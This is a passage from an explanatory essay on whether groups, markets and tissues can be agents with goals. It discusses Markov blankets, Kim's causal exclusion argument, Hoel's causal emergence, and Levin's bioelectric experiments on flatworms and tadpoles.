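Theory of mind alone helped the weaker agent find food faster but did not seem to improve the system's performance. Goal alignment alone improved the system's performance, but the weaker agent did worse than it had with theory of mind. With both abilities, the individual agents and the system did well.

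The simulation shows how individuals' abilities can affect a group's performance, but it is weak evidence that a larger agent emerged. To measure the system's free energy, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the pair, each in a separate world, and compared the agents' distances from the food with a bell curve centred on zero. They chose that curve themselves, so the expectation that the agents would be near the food came from them. Switching on goal alignment made both agents head for the shared target, which almost guarantees a better score. The copies never interact, and the system they make up has no sensory or active variables, so there is no group-level blanket to test. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest adding an environment that the whole system can sense and act on, which would come closer to the theory.

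Waade and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, took an approach closer to the intentional stance. They simulated a collective with its own Markov blanket that repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards, a standard task called a multi-armed bandit. They then treated the collective as researchers treat a single person in a psychology experiment, and estimated from its observations and choices what model of the task it seemed to use. Even in this simple setting, the group's model was related to its members' models in a complicated way, so one could not simply infer the group's model from theirs.

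This method attributes goals and beliefs to the group without assuming that they match those of its members. However, it will return some set of beliefs for almost any sequence of choices, so its estimates support a claim of group agency only if they also predict choices the researchers did not use to make them.

### Does a boundary make an agent?

Markov blankets come from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks, where every variable has one, whether or not it describes an agent. For example, suppose rain raises a river and the river damages a bridge. Once the river's level is known, knowing how much it rained does not help predict the damage. The river's level is therefore the Markov blanket of the damage, although the bridge is not an agent.

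In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a scientist's model and help with calculations, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that treating one as a real boundary requires further philosophical assumptions. The blankets a scientist finds also depend on which variables the model includes.

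In one of the published replies, *The Empire Strikes Back*, Maxwell Ramstead questions the distinction between the two kinds of blanket and appeals to instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools rather than literal descriptions of the world. For example, a physicist can treat a planet as a point without believing that it is one. De Vries's wording, that certain systems can be described "as if" they minimise free energy, fits this reply.

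A supporter could also answer that a blanket is only one of the three assumptions, and that the system must keep itself in a steady state. This requirement excludes temporary boundaries, but many things without goals are in a steady state. Friston's *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) applies the formalism to things in general, living or not.

The instrumentalist reply seems only to shift the problem. If a blanket is just a useful description, then a group is one agent only to the extent that this description predicts the group's behaviour better than the alternatives do. That standard is reasonable, but it makes prediction the test of agency, and a blanket becomes at most a sign of where to look for an agent.

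### Is a market one agent?

A market makes a good test case because it has no leader and its members want different things. Suppose the buyer of the q-th tonne of copper values it at 10 − q, and that tonne costs 2 + q to produce. People trade until value equals cost, which happens at 4 tonnes and a price of 6. The total gain from trade is 8q − q², which is also largest at 4 tonnes. If a mine closes and all costs rise by 2, trade falls to 3 tonnes, which again gives the largest total gain.

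A simple model with one agent that maximises the total gain therefore gives the same answers as a model with all the traders. By the causal test, this market is an agent with a goal that no trader needs to have. But the result depends on each trader being too small to influence the price, on traders' demand not changing as they become richer or poorer, and on there being only one equilibrium. The last condition fails in a bank run. Depositors are better off if they all leave their money in the bank than if they all rush to withdraw it, but either can happen, just as the two friends can end up at the station.

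Most real markets do less well on the free-energy test. Traders communicate through prices, and outsiders can affect the same prices by placing orders. If the price of copper rises and we learn that the usual traders bought nothing, we can infer that someone else did, so the boundary around the usual traders, like the one around the rowers, is not a Markov blanket. We could instead draw the boundary around everyone who might ever place an order, leaving things like the weather outside. The market would still need a steady state, which is doubtful if it is growing or prone to crashes.

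The two tests can also assign different goals to the same market. In the causal model, the market's goal is whatever utility function predicts how trade responds to changes such as a mine closing. The free-energy account treats the states the market usually occupies as its goal, so a copper market that spent most years in a slump would count as an agent that seeks slumps.

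## Do higher-level goals cause anything?

A model that treats a copper market as one agent maximising the gains from trade can predict how much copper will be sold, although the traders do the buying and selling. If their decisions are enough to cause every sale, the market's goal may be a convenient label that causes nothing. The same doubt applies to a rat's desire for food, since the rat's nerve cells are enough to move its legs.

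Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in relation to minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, they originally asked how an immaterial mind could act on a material body. Most no longer believe in immaterial minds, so they now ask how a mental property of a physical creature, such as wanting food, could affect what its body does.

### The exclusion argument

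The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that it could not, unless the mental property is really a physical one. Suppose a rat turns left at a junction because it wants the food on that side. Applied to the rat, his argument has four premises:

1. The rat's goal depends on its parts. It could not have had a different goal without some difference in its cells.
2. The goal is not identical to any particular state of the cells, because many different states would realise the same goal.
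3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here, motor neurons release a chemical that makes the leg muscles contract.
4. No event has two separate sufficient causes, apart from coincidences such as two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the causal exclusion principle.

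The cells were therefore sufficient to cause the turn, and since the goal is distinct from them, it has no causal role left. The goal also depends on the cells, so the two are not independent causes, as the gunmen were.

As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains, Kim accepted that mental states, such as desires, cause things. He therefore rejected nonreductive physicalism, which combines the second premise with the claim that everything is physical. On his view, the rat's goal can cause the turn only if it is nothing more than a state of the rat's body.

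The argument applies equally well to a firm and its employees, or to a cell and its molecules. If it is sound, only events at the lowest level of physics seem to cause anything, and a doctor who says that a gene causes a disease is wrong, or at least speaking loosely.

### Causes as things that make a difference

Critics most often reply by questioning the sense of "cause" used in the argument. In James Woodward's interventionist theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008), Christian List and Peter Menzies use a similar account, in which a cause must make a difference to its effect.

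The rat's goal passes this test, because the rat turns left if it wants the food and would not if it didn't. The exact state of all its cells at that moment was enough for the turn but made no difference to it. If the rat had not been in that state, it would probably have been in a very similar one, with a few ions in different places, and it would still have been hungry and turned left. Similarly, a thermometer's reading depends on the average energy of the air in the room, and millions of other arrangements of the particles would have given the same reading.

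List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others. Where small changes to the parts would not have altered the outcome, the principle can even favour the goal over the parts, because the goal is then the cause and the exact state of the parts is not. But if the rat is so undecided that one ion could make it turn right, the exact state does make a difference, and the goal alone does not determine which way the rat turns.

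Kim's defenders can answer that to cause something is to produce it, whatever would have happened otherwise. The case of the two gunmen supports this answer, because the victim would still have died if only one of them had missed, so a simple difference-making test implies that neither killed him. But Kim's defenders still need a theory of what production is. In *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, Raatikainen (2018) reviews the main theories of causation and argues that the premises of the exclusion argument do not fit well with any of them.

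### Changing a goal changes the parts

A further objection, raised by the philosopher Michael Baumgartner in 2009, uses the interventionists' own standards. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to change whether patients take it without also changing their diet, because the diet might be what cures them. But nobody can change a rat's goal without also changing its cells. Feeding the rat alters its blood sugar, hormones and neural activity, and these changes might explain its behaviour without the goal.

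Woodward replied that an experimenter should hold fixed only what can stay fixed while the suspected cause changes. A drug trial can hold diet fixed because a patient can take the drug without changing what she eats. But a rat cannot lose a desire without some change in its body, so its cells are not a rival explanation of its behaviour in the way that diet is a rival explanation of the patient's recovery. Scientists already test causes this way, since they could not show that heating water makes it boil if they had to keep the molecules moving at the same speed.

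Under the relaxed rule, however, no experiment could distinguish a goal that has effects of its own from one that merely accompanies the lower-level states that realise it. Interventionists have therefore largely set Kim's question aside rather than answering it. Their test can still show that some goals have no effect. If a firm changes its stated mission from profit to sustainability and every employee carries on as before, the stated mission was not causing the firm's decisions.

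### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi tried to settle the matter by measuring causal power. In 2013 they proposed that a higher level can have more causal power than the level below it, which they called causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) illustrates the idea with a four-state system. If the system is in state 1, 2 or 3, its next state is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and if it is in state 4, it stays there.

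Their measure, effective information, is the number of bits that an intervention on the present state gives about the next one. An experimenter puts the system in each of the four states equally often. One step later, all four states are again equally likely, so someone who doesn't know what she did faces 2 bits of uncertainty. If she chose state 4, knowing this removes all the uncertainty. If she chose one of the others, three equally likely states remain, which is log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. This happens three quarters of the time, so

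effective information = 2 − (3/4 × 1.58) = 0.81 bits

At the higher level, states 1 to 3 become a single state, A, and state 4 becomes B. The system always stays in whichever of these two states it starts in. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing her choice removes all of it. Effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than at the detailed level.

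Hoel explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy telephone line. A sender who uses all four states as signals can try to send 2 bits per step, but the receiver often confuses the first three. If the sender uses only A and B, a 12-bit message takes 12 steps instead of 6 but arrives without errors. On this view, a higher level is a code that removes noise from the relation between causes and effects.

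### Where the extra bits come from

Merging the states also changed the experiment. The experimenter chose one of the first three states 75 per cent of the time at the detailed level, but chose A, which stands for the same three states, only 50 per cent of the time at the merged level. The table shows what happens if both levels get the same interventions.

| Share of interventions on states 1–3 | Share on state 4 | Detailed level | Merged level |
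|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Within each row, both levels have the same number of bits. The gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the detailed level in the first row with the merged level in the second. In any system, merging can never add bits when the interventions match, because it only discards distinctions.

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), the philosophers Eberhardt and Lee focus their criticism on the measure's dependence on the choice of interventions. Hoel had acknowledged this dependence in 2016, writing that a change of scale can "warp" the distribution of interventions. He answered that the interventions that occur in nature may follow the pattern that suits the higher level. Eberhardt and Lee reply that they may equally well not follow it, so the measure shows at most what a system could do under well-chosen interventions.

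They also object that the theory can merge states that have different effects. Total cholesterol includes two types, HDL and LDL, and if these affect the heart differently, "raise total cholesterol" is an ambiguous instruction, because the result depends on which type increases. Hoel avoids the ambiguity by defining a change to a merged state as an equal mixture of changes to the states within it, but a real change need not be an equal mixture. Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. A firm that aims to grow may hire staff or buy a competitor, and these have different effects on the competitor's employees, so "the goal of growth" is a poor explanation of why those employees lost their jobs.

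In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson understood Hoel to be claiming that reductionism is false. The four-state example does not show that, since everything about A and B follows from the original four states.

### The revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that a higher level can be fully reducible to a lower one. He replaces effective information with a score between 0 and 1 that, unlike effective information, does not favour a description for having more states. The score is determinism plus specificity, minus 1. Determinism measures how surely each state fixes the next, and specificity measures how far different states lead to different results. In the example, the detailed level has a determinism of 0.41 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.41. The merged level has 1 for both, so it scores 1.

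A higher level also no longer displaces the lower one, because each level is credited only with what it adds to the level before it. If we first merge states 1 and 2 and then add state 3, the scores are 0.41, 0.58 and 1, so the three levels contribute 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. This would answer Kim's argument by dividing causation among the levels instead of assigning all of it to one. But the division is hard to take literally, because the middle level gets 0.17 for separating state 3 from states 1 and 2 even though all three behave identically.

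*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the calculation to every possible grouping of a system's states and argues that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. It also defends giving each level its own interventions. For example, a person testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" without counting the atoms in each position.

They are right that the new score can rise without any change in the interventions. If the experimenter keeps choosing states 1 to 3 three quarters of the time, merging those states still raises the score from 0.41 to 0.81. The number of bits stays at 0.81, but the score divides it by log₂ of the number of states, and merging lowers that divisor from 2 to 1. The score therefore measures how little of a description's detail is wasted. Its rise is a good reason to prefer the merged description, but a weaker reason to think that the merged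 level adds causation of its own.

There is little evidence from real systems yet. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes a study by Klein and colleagues that applied the original measure to protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species. The study generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. These networks record which proteins interact, not how a cell changes from one moment to the next, so they are only indirectly linked to what a cell does. Jansma and Hoel tested the revised theory only on artificial systems with at most 40 states and known probabilities. The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of states, and eight states already allow 4,140.

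### When a higher level is closed

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when we can predict what happens at a higher level without tracking the lower one. Their model is a computer program that sets c = a + b. Someone who knows a and b can work out c without knowing what the electrons in the transistors are doing.

They call a higher level informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full lower-level past does. If X is the lower level, Z the higher one and I the information that one thing gives about another, then

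I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

The merged states A and B are closed, because if we know that the system is in A, learning that it is in state 2 doesn't help us predict its future. If we instead group state 1 with 4 and state 2 with 3, the new level is not closed, because the system always stays in the first group from state 4 but only a third of the time from state 1.

Rosas and colleagues call a level causally closed if it already includes every lower-level distinction that matters to its future. One can then control the level without checking how the lower level realises it. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure, but add that closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the lower-level description leaves nothing out. If researchers have missed a hidden influence, closure shows only that the higher level's future can be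 predicted well from its own past.

Closure by itself is easy to achieve. Repeated throws of a die are closed, since nothing in the record, including past throws, predicts the next one. A description that merges all the states of a system into one is also closed. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by asking what computation a level carries out, and in both of these examples the level carries out none. Hoel objects more generally that closure identifies accurate descriptions without measuring what they add.

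*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) would make the condition stricter by also requiring a higher-level state to be informative enough to stand in for the lower-level states it summarises. Many goals would be unlikely to meet this requirement, since knowing that a rat wants food reveals little about any one of its cells.

Closure makes the interventionist reply more precise. The closer a goal-level description is to being closed, the less we can improve its predictions by adding facts about the parts. Such a description will rarely be fully closed. We may predict from a rat's hunger that it will reach the food, but a blood clot in its brain could stop it, and we could not predict that from a description that mentions only goals.

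### Downward causation

The accounts so far compare descriptions of one process. The cosmologist George Ellis makes a bolder claim in *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective*. He argues that higher levels act on lower ones, in three ways:

- They impose constraints that change over time. As a program runs, changing voltages switch transistors on and off and so direct the current.
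- They create, alter or remove lower-level parts. Networks of genes determine which proteins a cell contains.
- They connect the system to its surroundings. A computer's internal state does not fix what it will do next, because the user may press a key.

The radiator's changing target is a simple example of such a constraint. Ellis concludes that no physical level is causally closed by itself. If that is right, the exclusion argument loses its third premise.

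His examples do not quite establish this. The voltage at one transistor comes from charges elsewhere in the circuit, and the user's finger consists of atoms. A description of one transistor is incomplete, but a physical description that also covered the circuit, the user and their surroundings might be complete. Kim's argument requires only that this larger description be complete. Daniel McShea's upper direction faces a similar question, because the field that guides an organism is physical too.

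Ellis can answer that no ordinary system is isolated, so the description would have to cover the whole universe. Hoel points out that nobody could then intervene from outside. An interventionist could not speak of causes in such a model, so it would support Kim no more than Ellis.

Ellis also appeals to multiple realisation. The same program can run on chips with different instruction sets, where the electrons follow different paths to the same result. Changing the program changes the result, but changing only the chip does not. This is a good reason to call the program a cause, but it repeats the difference-making argument and doesn't require the program to move the electrons. Hoel complains that the term "top-down causation" conflates several things, including the effects of context and the relation between wholes and parts.

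### Causes without goals

None of these measures is defined in terms of goals. The four-state system is a perfect example of causal emergence by Hoel's standards, but it isn't goal-directed. If someone moves it from state 4 to state 1, it never returns, so it lacks persistence. It also lacks plasticity, because it cannot reach state 4 from any other state.

The reverse happens if all four states lead straight to state 1. The system then has both persistence and plasticity, but its effective information is zero because the experimenter's choice of starting state makes no difference to the next state. The revised score is also zero, and merging states does not raise it.

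A goal's effect can be measured only if the goal can vary. Suppose a thermostat's dial can be set to 18 or 20 degrees and the room can be at either temperature, which gives four states. At each step, the room takes the temperature on the dial. Grouping the states by dial setting gives 1 bit of effective information, while grouping them by the room's current temperature gives none. What happens next depends on the target and not on the starting temperature, which is a reasonable account of what it means for a goal to be a cause.

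However, a light switch and a bulb would give the same numbers if they replaced the dial and the room. The thermostat differs because its heater runs longer when someone opens a window, but the four states include neither the heater nor the window. A high score therefore cannot show that the variable with causal influence is a goal. Hoel suggests in *Now published* that free will would require a person's psychological states to contribute most of the causal power in her brain and body. Nobody has calculated such shares for a brain, and even a large share would not show that those states were goals.

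To test whether the rat's goal affects its behaviour, an experimenter has to change the goal and the obstacles separately. If the rat stops looking for food once it has eaten, its hunger was helping to cause the search. If a hungry rat finds another way round when the experimenter blocks the corridor, its hunger was directing it towards the food as well as making it run.

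## How do cells with goals of their own make an organism with goals?

Biologists can test whether growing tissue has goals much as they would test a hungry rat, by changing the goal and the obstacles separately. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a leg, the cells at the wound regrow the missing part and stop when the leg is complete, wherever the cut was. No single cell has a leg length or a number of toes, so if this growth has a target, it belongs to the cells as a group.

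Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has proposed where such a target might be and how cells might share it. Part of his account concerns voltages in tissue, which experimenters can measure and change. His claims about what counts as a mind or a self are more controversial.

### Problem-solving at every level

In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin (2023) argues that cells, tissues and organs can each adjust to injuries and internal changes and still complete their own tasks. He calls this organisation a multiscale competency architecture. He describes each task as movement through a "space", the range of states open to a system. A cell that turns genes on and off moves through one space, and a group of cells that reshapes an embryo moves through another. A cell that is helping to form a leg also keeps regulating its own chemistry. Levin follows William James in defining intelligence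 as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. By this definition, a thermostat has very little intelligence because it has only one means of reaching its goal.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe flatworms that solve a problem by changing their gene activity. Barium blocks cells' potassium channels, and worms placed in it quickly lose their heads to disintegration. They then grow new heads that work in barium, using only a handful of new genes out of tens of thousands, although nothing in their history had prepared them for barium.

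In a normal newt, eight to ten cells form the wall of a kidney tubule in cross-section. If experimenters give the newt extra copies of its genome, its cells grow larger, and fewer of them make a tubule of the same size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around to form the tube by itself, reaching the usual result through a different molecular mechanism.

Tadpoles can see with eyes that experimenters have grafted onto their tails. The nerves from these eyes reach the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the animals learn tasks that depend on vision. Levin thinks such flexibility makes evolution easier. If a mutation moves one organ, the rest of the body may adjust, so several matching mutations don't have to occur at once.

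### The cognitive light cone

*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) defines a self as anything that pursues goals. Its boundary depends on how far away in space and time it can measure, model and try to affect events. Levin calls this region a cognitive light cone, after the cone that physicists draw around the events a flash of light could reach. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a few minutes, while a person can work to steady world food prices in a century she will not live to see.

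The cone measures the size of a system's goals, which may differ greatly from the size of its effects. For example, a virus can start a pandemic without having a goal of that size.

Cones are hard to compare because they have more than one dimension. A honeybee navigates over long distances but may not look far ahead in time, so its cone is wide but short. Pezzulo and Levin add further dimensions, including how many means a system has and how complex its problems are. They accept that these can vary independently, so it is often impossible to say which of two systems has the larger cone. For now, the cone is more useful for describing a change within one system, such as cells joining to form a tissue, than for ranking different systems.

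In Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), selves can be nested, and a higher-level self changes which options are open or easy for the selves below it. A cell can then take its easiest option and still serve a goal of the tissue. This resembles Bennett's layers, in which each policy restricts what the next layer can do, except that here the higher level restricts the lower one. Levin also explains cancer partly as a shrinking of the cognitive light cone (the scale of the goals a self can pursue) back to the scale of a cell.

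### How cells could share a target

Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Proteins called ion channels set this voltage by letting charged atoms through, and small pores called gap junctions let it spread between neighbouring cells. The voltage influences which genes a cell uses and whether it divides. Levin hypothesises that the pattern of voltages across a tissue can act as the tissue's target, much as the requested total g did for the radiator.

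Two cells are enough to show what gap junctions do. Suppose that, on their own, the cells would settle at −60 and −20 millivolts. Each cell's channels pull it towards its own value with a strength of 1, and the gap junctions pull the two voltages together with a strength of k. The voltages stop changing when the pulls on each cell balance:

(−60 − V₁) + k(V₂ − V₁) = 0

(−20 − V₂) + k(V₁ − V₂) = 0

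With no gap junctions (k = 0), the cells stay at −60 and −20. With k = 1 they settle at about −47 and −33, and with k = 10 at about −41 and −39, so they behave almost as one electrical unit. Blocking the junctions breaks a large region of similar voltage into smaller ones.

Sharing a voltage is not enough for a memory. The two equations have only one solution for each k, so the cells would return to it after any disturbance. A memory needs at least two stable states. Channels that respond to voltage can provide them, because a small change in voltage can then open channels that enlarge the change. A simple equation with this property is

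x′ = x − x³

where x is the voltage measured from a midpoint, in convenient units. The voltage can rest at 1 or at −1. If a disturbance pushes it from 1 down to 0.2, it returns to 1. If the disturbance pushes it to −0.2, it goes on to −1 and stays there after the disturbance has ended. A network of such cells could hold different patterns with the same genes, and a brief event could switch it from one pattern to another.

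Groups of embryonic cells make some choices together. When experimenters disrupt the signals that distinguish left from right in an early frog embryo, each side becomes "left" or "right" at random, but all the cells on that side take the same identity instead of forming a speckled mixture. This is good evidence that the cells coordinate, although they could do so without having a target.

### Changing the obstacles: tadpole faces

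Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, tested whether a frog's face can correct itself. They injected RNA into one cell of two-cell embryos, which deformed one side of the face, and tracked 32 landmarks as the tadpoles grew. The deformities became less pronounced, and displaced structures moved towards their usual places along paths they do not take in normal development.

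If each organ carried out a fixed series of movements, an eye that started in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place. Something in the tissue must therefore respond to the error. Neighbouring tissues might push and pull each other until the forces balance, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, and this would not need a stored picture of a face.

Tadpoles' ability to correct facial defects also has limits. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) deformed the faces of tadpoles with two drugs and measured 24 to 30 animals per treatment. Defects caused by thioridazine, an antipsychotic, largely disappeared, although some jaw cartilages remained slightly abnormal. Defects caused by ivermectin, an antiparasitic, persisted or got worse. One cartilage, the ceratohyal,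 was about equally misshapen in both groups at first but recovered only in the thioridazine group, so the size of the initial error does not explain the difference.

Ivermectin can alter cells' voltage by opening chloride channels, which fits Levin's hypothesis. However, the ivermectin tadpoles also had far fewer nerves in their faces, and Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves help start or coordinate the repair. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

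### Changing the goal: two-headed flatworms

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to spring water. Three weeks after the first cut, they cut the regrown worms again, this time without octanol.

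| Worms that were cut | Conditions afterwards | Number | Grew two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol, then water | Nearly 600 | 25% |
| Two-headed worms from the first round | Water only | 100 | 100% |
| Normal-looking worms from the first round | Water only | 155 | 23% |

The octanol leaves the tissue within a day, so it could not have acted directly in the second round of regrowth. Two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads when cut again over several months.

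The last row is more surprising because about a quarter of the normal-looking worms, which seemed to have escaped the drug's effects, also grew two heads when cut again. If each cut gives a normal-looking worm a one in four chance of growing a second head, and two-headed worms never change back by themselves, the share with two heads after n cuts is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ. This is 25 per cent after the first cut, 44 per cent after the second and 58 per cent after the third.

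Durant and colleagues found that these worms differed from untreated ones in voltage, but found no difference in tissue structure, key genes for head and tail, or the distribution of stem cells. Changing the voltage with another drug during regrowth could turn two-headed worms back into one-headed ones, so the voltage seems to help cause the body plan as well as indicate it. The dye they used to measure voltage shows only the outer few layers of cells, so the pattern deeper inside remains unknown. Octanol might affect more than gap junctions, but silencing three gap-junction genes also produces two-headed worms.

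*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) reports that octanol can cause another flatworm species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, to grow heads shaped like those of other species. Over the following weeks, these heads change back to the usual shape. Octanol seems to have diverted *Girardia* from its target shape without changing the target, whereas it changed the target in Durant's worms.

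### What did the neurons playing Pong learn?

In these experiments the cells built bodies, as cells have done for hundreds of millions of years. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) gave cells a task with no such history. They grew human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes, about a million cells in each culture, and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

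The culture received a short, regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The idea came from Friston's free energy principle, which implies that the neurons should change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of 399 sessions with the following fifteen. Rallies became significantly longer only for the neurons that received information about the ball, and not for grids without cells, neurons that got no information, or a paddle driven by random noise. The human neurons started out worse than most of these controls and ended up better. In a second experiment with 486 sessions, the cultures improved during play only if they received both the regular and the random stimulation. They did not improve if a miss was followed by silence or if the game simply continued after a miss. The cultures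 also showed no significant improvement from one day to the next over three days.

Much of the dispute that followed was about the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues used it to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balcı and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2023 that the results did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, and the experiment did not test for that, so the criticism of the title seems right.

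The evidence that the human neurons learned Pong is weaker than it looks from the reported p-value for their improvement, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The p-value is that small only if each of the 138 sessions counts as an independent trial, but the sessions came from only 11 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent. The comparison between kinds of feedback still supports some form of learning.

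Even if a culture learned to hit the ball, its goal may have been regular stimulation, with hitting the ball only a means of getting it. An experimenter could test this by swapping the feedback, so that a miss brought the regular pulse. If the culture then learned to miss, hitting the ball was only a means. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared the cultures with reinforcement-learning programs and found that the cultures generally did better when both had the same limited amount of play. This is evidence about how quickly the neurons learn, but it doesn't show whether their goal is to hit the ball or to get regular stimulation.

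### Two simulations of goals that scale up

Léo Pio-Lopez and colleagues tried to reproduce the step from cells' goals to a body's goal in *The Scaling of Goals from Cellular to Anatomical Homeostasis* (2023). Their simulated cells occupied a grid, and each had to keep its energy at a workable level. Small neural networks controlled the cells, and simulated evolution modified these networks. The tissue had to form three bands, like the stripes of the French flag, a standard model of how an embryo lays out its head, middle and tail.

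The evolved tissues formed the bands, partly by passing a stress signal from cell to cell. They also repaired the pattern after a disturbance and kept it for a long time, although they had not been selected for either ability. Some tissues suddenly rearranged themselves long after they had settled. The researchers then looked for a similar late change in regenerating planarians and found one, which gives the model some support outside the simulation.

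The researchers chose the three-stripe pattern, and selection favoured tissues that produced it. The pattern did not follow from the cells' own goal of keeping their energy steady. The simulation therefore shows how selection can recruit self-regulating cells for a larger task, and how the tissue can then pursue that task persistently. It leaves the choice of the higher goal to selection, as Powers's theory did.

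Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin used an even simpler system in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2025). Normally one program sorts a whole list of numbers. Here each number followed its own rule, such as swapping places with the number on its right if that number was smaller. Some numbers were "damaged" and did not carry out their rule. This method tolerated the damage better than conventional sorting programs did.

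Zhang and colleagues also found that a list could become less ordered before it became more ordered, which they compared to delayed gratification. A list of four numbers shows how this can happen with the rule above.

| List | Neighbouring pairs in order, out of 3 | All pairs in the wrong order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 2 | 1 |
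| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

The list gets worse before it gets better by the first measure, but it improves at every step by the second, so the second measure shows no temporary setback for the sake of a later gain. Zhang and colleagues reported more detours in some cases when more numbers were damaged, so the choice of measure may not explain every detour.

In mixed lists, where each number followed one of two rules, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster for a time, although neither rule included an instruction to do so. This is surprising in such familiar programs. To show that clustering is a goal, however, one would have to break up the clusters and see whether they formed again, and the sorting itself eventually breaks them up.

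### Do "goal" and "intelligence" add anything?

A molecular biologist could accept every result on flatworms without using the word "goal". *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* describes how silencing the gene for β-catenin, a protein in a well-known signalling pathway, can produce worms with heads all the way round. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, built a computer model of such signals (2019) that accounts for the head and tail patterns in a wide range of experiments. Their tests of its predictions also suggested that the nervous system helps guide regeneration. A piece of a two-headed worm might then regrow two heads because the nerves it inherits lead to a head at each end. If so, calling this arrangement of nerves a goal may only give it another name.

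Levin replies that he means "goal" in the sense of control theory. He judges metaphors by whether they improve prediction and control in new experiments, and he considers it as serious a mistake to overlook a system's cognitive abilities as to imagine them. He also argues that it may be easier to change a tissue's target and leave the details to the cells, as people set a thermostat without understanding its wiring, because nobody can yet work out which genes would produce a desired anatomy. Biologists have the genomes of both the frog and the axolotl, but they cannot predict whether an embryo made of cells from both would grow legs as a tadpole.

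A simple signal can make cells build a complicated structure. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes tadpoles that regrew lost legs, complete with toes, after researchers changed the voltage at the wound. The change in voltage contained no information about toes. This result alone doesn't show that the cells were pursuing a goal, because a simple signal can also start a fixed programme, as when the start button of a washing machine begins a cycle that runs the same way whether or not the clothes are clean.

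Tadpole faces are better evidence of a goal, because the tissue responds to errors. But biologists who relied on the goal alone would have expected the ivermectin tadpoles to recover too. According to Jones and colleagues, earlier researchers had assumed that tadpoles could start to repair almost any facial defect unless a structure was completely missing. To predict which faces recover, biologists will probably need to know about the nerves, genes and voltages involved.

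Levin's reply is most convincing for the flatworms. Durant and colleagues at first took the normal-looking worms for animals that the drug had failed to affect. The idea of a stored target gave them a reason to cut those worms again, which revealed a change that their examination of tissues and genes had missed. The terms "target" and "memory" were therefore useful here, even if the memory turns out to lie partly in the nerves. "Intelligence" and "self" were less useful, since a biologist who thought of the tissue as a switch with two stable positions could have planned the same experiment. Levin himself says in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that one can test his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting his broader claims about minds.

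## What keeps the parts working for the whole?

A cell that helps a tadpole regrow its leg will die with the frog, and only eggs or sperm can leave descendants that outlive the frog. If the cell kept dividing instead of helping, it would have more descendants while the frog lived, but the frog might have none. Levin points out that an animal's cells descend from free-living cells that had all the abilities needed to survive alone, so evolution had to restrain these abilities as well as use them.

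### How a part can gain while its group loses

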